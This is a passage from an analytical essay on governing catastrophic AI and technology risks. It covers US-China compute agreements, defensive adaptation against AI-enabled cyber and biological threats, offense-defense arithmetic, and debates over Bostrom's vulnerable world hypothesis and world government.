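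China might gain more from an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* argues that an enforced tie would favour China because it is behind. But Chinese leaders would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, and China's own proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization, does not require a halt.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that the US and Chinese governments had announced the resumption of official talks on AI. Researchers had kept meeting in the meantime. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* cites a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026, but finds no coordination between the governments on rules or enforcement.

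Britain offered to mediate. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had presented the country as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and might not work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

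Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These demands are much weaker than a cap, so they should be easier to accept. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and, through the European Union, the Netherlands, so it covers most of the chip supply chain except Taiwan. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, stresses that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

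### What a temporary agreement would buy

Supporters of these plans mostly accept that an agreement might not last. Scher and colleagues think even a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Their draft begins with small steps, such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs, which two governments that distrust each other could try before accepting inspections.

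AI companies could start sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company record how it uses its computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting research on making AI more capable to 15 per cent of that power from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to make AI safe. Governments would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or Plan S, and would already have a tested way of checking what companies do.

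A delay can also make the eventual race faster. Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres, and if the deal collapsed they could use them all for the forbidden work. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder". Kokotajlo accepts that it could be 10 or even 100 times what companies would have had at the start, and he wants the parties to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. That promise would be hard to keep, because a government that had just decided to race would have a strong reason to save them. A version of Plan A that limited the number of chips instead would leave less to destroy.

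Kokotajlo's group thinks something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

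## Defence as a substitute for agreement

Defence can make an attack fail whether or not the attacker would ever sign or keep an agreement. If defences would stop a cult's engineered plague after a few dozen cases, the cult is no longer a capable actor, meaning one able to cause a global catastrophe, whatever it intends. Good enough defences therefore lower *E*, the number of capable actors in Sotos's formula, without anyone's consent.

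A partial defence still helps by making a successful attack more expensive. If cheaper technology cuts the cost of an attack tenfold and better defences raise the cost of succeeding tenfold, no more actors can afford a successful attack than before.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends defence partly because most strategies for managing AI risk become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Those strategies try to influence which systems developers build and who gets them. Adaptation instead reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread.

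### How much time defenders get

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the best models and the widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The idea is similar to Heim and Pilz's "critical period", but Toner's buffer starts once the capability is clearly forecast, which may be before any model has it.

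Toner doubts that governments can keep a given level of capability away from terrorists for ever. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. But she favours short delays, which give defenders more time.

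For cyber attacks, she suggests using that time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models' abilities into common defensive software, and plan for recovery. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She calls these suggestions a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

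The timing is simple arithmetic. Let *F* be the time between a clear forecast and the first model with the capability, *L* the time until such models are widely available, and *W* the time it takes to put defences in place. The defences are ready in time if

*W* ≤ *F* + *L*.

In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by roughly six months. With that lag (*L*), a defence that takes two years has to start 18 months before the first dangerous model exists if it is to be ready when open models catch up. Delaying open releases lengthens *L*, and better tests of what models can nearly do lengthen the warning before the first dangerous model (*F*).

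Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, in which case *L* is close to zero. She is less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

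### What happens when both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of their models, a piece of software has *N* unknown flaws. The attacker has the resources to find *A* of them and the defender *D*, and each finds a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. On average, their number is

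*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

With ten flaws, the model gives these results.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker who finds as many | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools for finding flaws help the attacker. Those tools start to help the defender once the defender can find most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is far more than twice as useful if it covers the whole border instead of half. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the end of the Maginot Line, a string of French forts that stopped short of the Belgian border.

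The model has only one attacker, but it can be extended to many. Suppose the defender has found and fixed eight of the ten flaws, and each attacker can find only one. A single attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw, but a hundred working independently will almost certainly find both remaining flaws between them. Every missed flaw is therefore dangerous when there are many attackers. However, fixing a flaw stops all of them from using it, whereas a treaty has to restrain each new actor separately.

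Automated tools might help defenders sooner than the table suggests, because two sides with similar tools will tend to find the same flaws. But programmers keep adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

Missile defence does not follow this pattern, because interceptors sometimes miss. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 90 per cent of the time, on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever launch enough interceptors to close every path to the target. Missile defence can also be dangerous, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first. That fear was one reason the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in the ABM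 Treaty.

### Cyber attacks in 2026

AI makes software flaws easier to find for both attackers and defenders. Because of the performance effect, the leading developers usually have the best tools first, and in 2026 they gave defenders access to some of them. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to secure critical software with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and later gave selected defenders the more advanced Mythos 5, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In September OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

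Defenders have found many flaws. Before Mythos Preview, the record for serious flaws published in one month was about 490. Epoch AI counted about five times as many in July 2026. Anthropic credits Project Glasswing alone with over 10,000. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly explain some of the increase, but more people may also have been looking.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Until then, publishing the flaw can help attackers, who no longer need to find it themselves. Three security experts warned in March that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

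The buffer also seems short. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported growing concern about cheaper models.

So far there is no sign of a wave of attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June, around the launch of Claude Fable 5, and again in September. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), however, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 in which the attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November.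 AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

Both findings could be right. A few hundred attacks might affect too few people to show up in a national poll, and part of the rise may come from security companies looking harder for AI. Neither source is much help in estimating the chance of a rare attack that shuts down a country's power grid.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

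In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a future standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this affected no system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before disclosing this publicly, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public.

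A replacement was already available because cryptographers had been preparing for a different threat. Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption, so the United States had adopted "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, which the new weaknesses do not affect. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued that AI could not have become good at breaking codes at a better time, since the world was already replacing the old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems on which cryptography depends.

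Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to the new standards several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If another developer repeated their discoveries after the usual lag of about six months, even these two companies might only just finish in time. Most organizations will probably take longer.

The switch to quantum-resistant encryption will come too late for some secrets. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a 2 December advisory in which the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wants operators to be able to replace one algorithm with another quickly. That would help if somebody found a weakness in the new standards too.

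### Defences against disease

A defence can stop an epidemic without blocking all transmission. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, and protective measures block a fraction *b* of transmission, the outbreak shrinks when *R*(1 − *b*) is less than 1. This means blocking just over two thirds of transmission if *R* is 3, and more than 90 per cent if *R* is 10. Two measures that each independently block half of transmission together leave a quarter of it, which lowers an *R* of 3 to 0.75.

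Early detection keeps an outbreak small. If infections double every week, detecting the outbreak three weeks sooner means the response begins with an eighth as many people infected. Doctors usually notice a new disease when patients appear with unusual symptoms, but HIV spread for decades before they described AIDS in 1981. Laboratories can instead sequence the genetic material in sewage, which may reveal a new pathogen before anyone knows to look for it. The price of reading DNA has fallen much faster than the price of writing it, which has favoured defenders. Early in an outbreak, though, the pathogen makes up only a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage.

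Respirators and clean air work against almost any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has identified. A reusable respirator with filters costs about $30 and keeps for years, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost roughly $1.5 billion. The respirators have to be stockpiled, because everyone will want them at once, as hospitals found with masks in 2020. A portable air filter for a classroom costs perhaps $300, so equipping a million classrooms would cost about $300 million. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, may do more. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that they reduced live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by over 98 per cent with these lamps. A crowded restaurant would be harder to protect, and researchers know less about the effects of many years of exposure.

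Vaccines take the longest. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March, but no Western government authorized a Covid vaccine until Britain did in December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused at least 3 million deaths in 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut the time to 100 days, and sought $3.5 billion for its five-year plan. But 1,000 cases would still grow to 20 million in that time if infections doubled every week. Respirators and clean air would have to slow the spread until a vaccine was ready.

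Moderna's experience shows why better AI might not speed up biological defence much. The company designed its vaccine in two days, and most of the remaining time went on testing, manufacturing and approval. Deployment is also slower than for software. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices within days, but somebody has to give each injection and install each germicidal lamp. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that better models would not be enough to defend against them.

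### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. That would leave more time to adapt than one would expect from the models' test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a single leaked model can defeat a policy of restricting access to AI. A request for a persuasive email can also look the same whether the user is selling something or stealing passwords, so they would rather stop the fraud with email filters.

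The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and the essay argues that AI has no comparable bottleneck. This is true of copying a model, but less so of training one, which will probably depend on scarce chips for several more years.

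Slow organizations are also a problem for defenders. A hospital may take years to replace old software, while a criminal can download a new model in an afternoon.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that some harms may have no affordable defence. After eight decades of research, no country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. Heim and Pilz want governments to watch for capabilities that are inherently hard to defend against, and to prepare ways to delay their spread substantially, including tighter control of computing power. Restricting computing power would again require agreement among the states that control the chips.

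### Who pays for defence

Some defences are public goods that one rich state, or even one company, can supply. Whoever repairs a widely used program protects everyone who installs the repair. Respirators mainly protect the country that buys them, so each government has a reason to buy its own without a treaty. Vaccines are a mix of the two, because knowledge of how to make one can help everybody but each dose goes to one person. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid vaccine.

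A rich state can also gain by paying for defences abroad. In the late 1960s the United States spent about $150 million a year protecting itself from smallpox, mostly by vaccinating its own people. The worldwide campaign that eradicated the disease cost about $300 million, so the United States could have paid for all of it and recovered the money within a few years. The campaign had to succeed in every country where smallpox was spreading, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Unlike a weapons ban, it did not require any government to give up something it wanted.

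## Whether only a world authority could cover many capable actors

Some attacks may have no affordable defence. If the means to carry one out became common, treaties, clubs and controls on inputs might all fail. Bostrom considers two much stronger remedies for this case. One is police who can stop almost anyone in their country from carrying out such an attack. The other is a *world authority* able to compel every state.

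His argument starts from the semi-anarchic default condition, meaning today's world, where policing is limited, cooperation between states is unreliable and people's motives vary widely. Even well-run countries are partly in this condition, since murders still happen there.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of this condition. If the hypothesis is true, his argument runs as follows:

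1. Stopping technological development everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Giving up a few dangerous lines of research only buys time.
2. Nobody can change human motives enough to eliminate the few people who would destroy civilization at any cost to themselves.
3. Punishment does not deter these people, so states must catch them while they are still preparing, and must almost never fail.
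4. Some states may refuse to do this. If a single attack could kill billions, one such state leaves everyone exposed.
5. The world therefore also needs a way to make that state comply.

Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not conclude that governments should build all this, and he deliberately says little about the drawbacks.

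### What near-perfect policing would take

To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted recordings, and AI software interprets what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and software monitor the officers for abuse.

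Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the system cost about $140 a person each year. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost today. But Bostrom expects the price to fall as cameras, data storage and AI get cheaper, so some of the trends that add capable actors would also make it cheaper to watch them.

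How reliable the police must be depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose one person in a million worldwide, or 8,000 people, would each try once to use a catastrophic weapon. If each success destroyed a city, police who stopped 99 per cent of the attempts would still lose 80 cities, which civilization might survive. If one success could kill billions, stopping 99.99 per cent of the attempts would still leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

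Without universal monitoring, a frightened government might lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few major cities, the public would probably accept detaining a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people. Even this ratio would require a remarkably good test, because one that caught every plotter and wrongly accused only one other person in a thousand would accuse about eight million innocent people. Bostrom also mentions milder versions, in which suspects would wear tags or lose access to dangerous equipment.

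A government could not build such a system after the danger appeared. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, which might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

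### Whether every state has to comply

For some technologies, an agreement needs to cover only a minority of states. If only superpowers can build a weapon, the agreement has to restrain only them. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to help in that case, and Bostrom suspects it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their people. If a weapon requires an advanced laboratory, the agreement has to cover the states that have such laboratories or could soon acquire them.

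Bostrom's claim about a single refusing state is strongest when the means of attack are available everywhere and one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the states that contain 99 per cent of the world's people stop 99.99 per cent of attempts, and the rest stop half. If 8,000 attempts are spread evenly across the world's population, about 41 succeed, and 40 of those come from the other 1 per cent of people. The real result would probably be worse, because attackers could move to the countries with the weakest police.

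The refusing state may be well run. Bostrom's example is a country whose constitution protects privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, because both put their neighbours at risk. The comparison is much weaker if the harm stays local. A state that failed to stop people building small nuclear bombs would mainly endanger itself and its neighbours, and more distant countries could try to keep the bombs out.

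### Policing in parallel

States can also promise each other to police their own people. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires each party to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council went further in Resolution 1540, ordering every state to adopt and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

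The Security Council is the closest existing thing to a world authority, because it can bind states that have not agreed to a particular order. But each of its five permanent members can veto any measure against itself, and many governments have only partly carried out Resolution 1540.

Governments should find it easier to accept a treaty on policing than one on disarmament. A state that arrests its own terrorists protects its people without giving up weapons that its rivals keep. Outright refusals might therefore be rare, and clubs of states could pressure the governments that did refuse.

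A different problem is that some governments want to stop attacks but are too weak to do so. Suppose half of the 40 successful attacks in the earlier example came from such countries. Orders from a world authority would not prevent those 20 attacks. The authority would have to provide money, equipment and trained police, which rich states could do just as well under a treaty.

A world authority would have to find lone attackers much as states do, with local officers and information. It might share intelligence across borders more easily. But its main advantage over a treaty would be the power to overrule a government that could police its people and refused to, or one that wanted the weapon for itself.

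It is hard to see how such an authority would come into being. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Only the United States had the bomb, so there was just one nuclear power to satisfy, but the Soviet Union still rejected the plan. It wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it would not give up its veto.

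States that cannot agree on a treaty seem unlikely to agree on a world authority, which would take away much more of their independence. But they would have to agree to one only once, whereas each new dangerous technology might otherwise need its own treaty. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory do the same job by imposing its will in an emergency. But any state that tried to become that dominant would alarm its rivals, and might start the kind of war the authority was meant to prevent.

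### Is the danger large enough?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the problem is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper of the same name, he writes that he has seen no data yet showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or computers. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend. By one index, nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

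The falling prices of AI and DNA don't fully answer Hanson, because they measure the cost of inputs, while he is asking about harm. The small number of recorded biological attacks also supports him. But a flat trend cannot rule out a sudden jump. For example, nobody could have predicted the bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 from a 1944 chart of the most destructive bombs.

Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". If governments plan around very unlikely disasters that call for more central power, he argues, they should also consider very unlikely disasters that central power could cause. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh the two against each other.

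The philosopher Michael Huemer had until recently thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism, but *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer 2020) presents one that resembles Bostrom's. He argues that technology generally lets people do more at less cost, and that almost any technology can be used to do harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everybody cheaply, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies or build defences, but they might not foresee every threat. Huemer's remaining option is to monitor everyone closely, especially government officials, and he asks readers to suggest a better one.

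One reader suggested making sellers liable for what their customers do, so that sellers would check buyers carefully. This form of input control would leave most people unwatched. Huemer's own argument depends heavily on his belief that defence generally loses to attack, which is often true of missiles but less so of software.

Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic about defence. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), he argues that useful inventions vastly outnumber disastrous ones, so every dangerous technology probably has at least one antidote. Faster progress would then shorten the time people spend without that antidote. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could provide the protection that Bostrom assigns to the police.

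But having many useful inventions does not guarantee a defence against every danger, and there is still none against nuclear weapons. Faster invention also helps less when most of the delay comes from testing and deploying a defence, as it did with Covid vaccines.

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of surveillance and concludes that watching everyone in the world is not currently a good idea. Bostrom's paper is compatible with that conclusion because he leaves open whether his hypothesis is true.

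### The danger of a lasting tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that strong surveillance would help despots put down rebellions. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently.

Econlib (2005) explains why a totalitarian world government might last. A totalitarian state needs each new generation of leaders to believe in it. While freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out outside influences. Econlib therefore argues that movement towards world government is the great political danger.

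Tabarrok points out that states have come closer than anyone else to the scale of devastation Bostrom describes. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world state created to prevent dangerous inventions would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, block harmless inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and develop the most destructive weapons for itself. An AI system that watched everybody and could send armed police might also be extremely dangerous.

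Tabarrok adds that governments often have the power to solve a problem but choose not to. For example, many subsidize fossil fuels when they could tax them. Special interests could have just as much influence over a world government, and voters would find it harder to supervise. He accepts, however, that more modest international policing of the riskiest technologies could help.

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson argues that any power may eventually make a fatal mistake, through despair or bad judgement. If one of many powers destroys itself, others take over its land and resources, but nobody is left to do so if a world government destroys itself.

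This is a good argument for having many powers, but only as long as each can destroy only itself. If each of a hundred powers could end civilization, there would be many more chances for a fatal mistake than if there were only one power. The argument is therefore weakest in the situation Bostrom worries about.

In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson doubts that existing forms of government could run the whole world for long. He worries more about a competent world government with bad goals, which could prevent rivals from arising and keep its people comfortable while humanity slowly declined towards extinction.

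IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* responds to such fears by arguing that people notice what governments do wrong and overlook the harm of having no government. It argues that the worst excesses of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than the absence of government did in Somalia. But the comparison does little to support a world authority, because the alternative is nearly 200 national governments, most of which keep order reasonably well.

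Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it was meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this possibility after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would destroy civilization, so tighter control could produce more of them, which would seem to justify even tighter control.

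A novel can't show how often this happens, but the effect could matter without being large. If surveillance stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts but doubled the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 55 to 80 per cent.

Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous ones. This would not require surveillance of the public. But a good map would also help attackers find the dangerous technologies, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous knowledge in this way.

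Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's panopticon and suspects there are other solutions. He still asks whether surveillance could protect liberty. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet he thinks companies like Apple have done surprisingly little harm with that knowledge. He suggests working towards "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and not restrict other freedoms. He sees plenty of room for improvement because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight.

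Bostrom suggests that a system could require permission from several independent parties before it revealed anything, and could then reveal only what an official legitimately needed. These safeguards would make casual abuse harder, but they would protect less against a world government that could arrest everyone whose permission it needed.

A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the yearly chance of catastrophe under the best alternative, and *r* the chance that remains under a world authority. Let *t* be the yearly chance that the authority becomes a lasting tyranny, and *w* how bad that would be compared with the catastrophe. The authority is the better choice only if

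*q* > *r* + *t* × *w*.

Suppose the authority would prevent every catastrophe but had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. The authority would not be worth having in the earlier illustration with nine capable actors, where the yearly risk of catastrophe was 0.9 per cent. It would be worth having with 10,000 actors, where the risk was 9.5 per cent, but not if tyranny were ten times as bad as catastrophe.

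There has never been a world government, so there is no historical record from which to estimate *t*. *w* should arguably be larger than 1, because a tyranny without rivals might never end, whereas humanity could rebuild after what Bostrom counts as devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the population. States can also leave a treaty that turns out to be unnecessary, while a world authority might refuse to dissolve itself. Both points are reasons to try every other option first.

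### Matching the instrument to the case

Only an unusual combination of conditions would make a world authority the least coercive instrument that could work. Many people would need to have the means to cause a catastrophe, with no scarce input left to control. A single failure would have to be intolerable, and defences inadequate. At least one government would also have to refuse to police its people, whatever other states offered or threatened.

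Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers and might not work for long. As the cost of a capability falls, a technology can move down the table below. The last four cases in the table are hypothetical.

| Case | Actors with the means | Visibility of preparation | Harm from one failure | Available defence | Least coercive instrument that could work |
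|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear arsenals | A few states | High | Possibly global | Almost none | Few-party treaty |
| AI training that needs huge data centres | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High | Possibly global | Uncertain | Few-party treaty |
| Unsafe work in high-risk laboratories | Dozens of states | Fairly high | An epidemic, possibly global | Partial | Club |
| Biological weapons that require made-to-order DNA | Many trained people | Low, except to DNA suppliers | Possibly global | Partial | Input control |
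| Cyber attacks using downloadable AI models | Millions of people | Low | Usually limited | Good where users install fixes quickly | Universal treaty with national policing |
| Small nuclear bombs that five people could build in a year | Many groups | Moderate | Part of a city | Almost none | Universal treaty with national policing |
| A plague that five people could make in a year, if every government polices well | Many groups | Moderate | Billions of deaths | None in time | Universal treaty with national policing |
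| The same plague, if one capable government refuses to police | Many groups | Moderate | Billions of deaths | None in time | World authority |
| A plague that anyone could make at home in a day | Billions of people | Almost none | Billions of deaths | None in time | World authority with constant surveillance, which might still fail |
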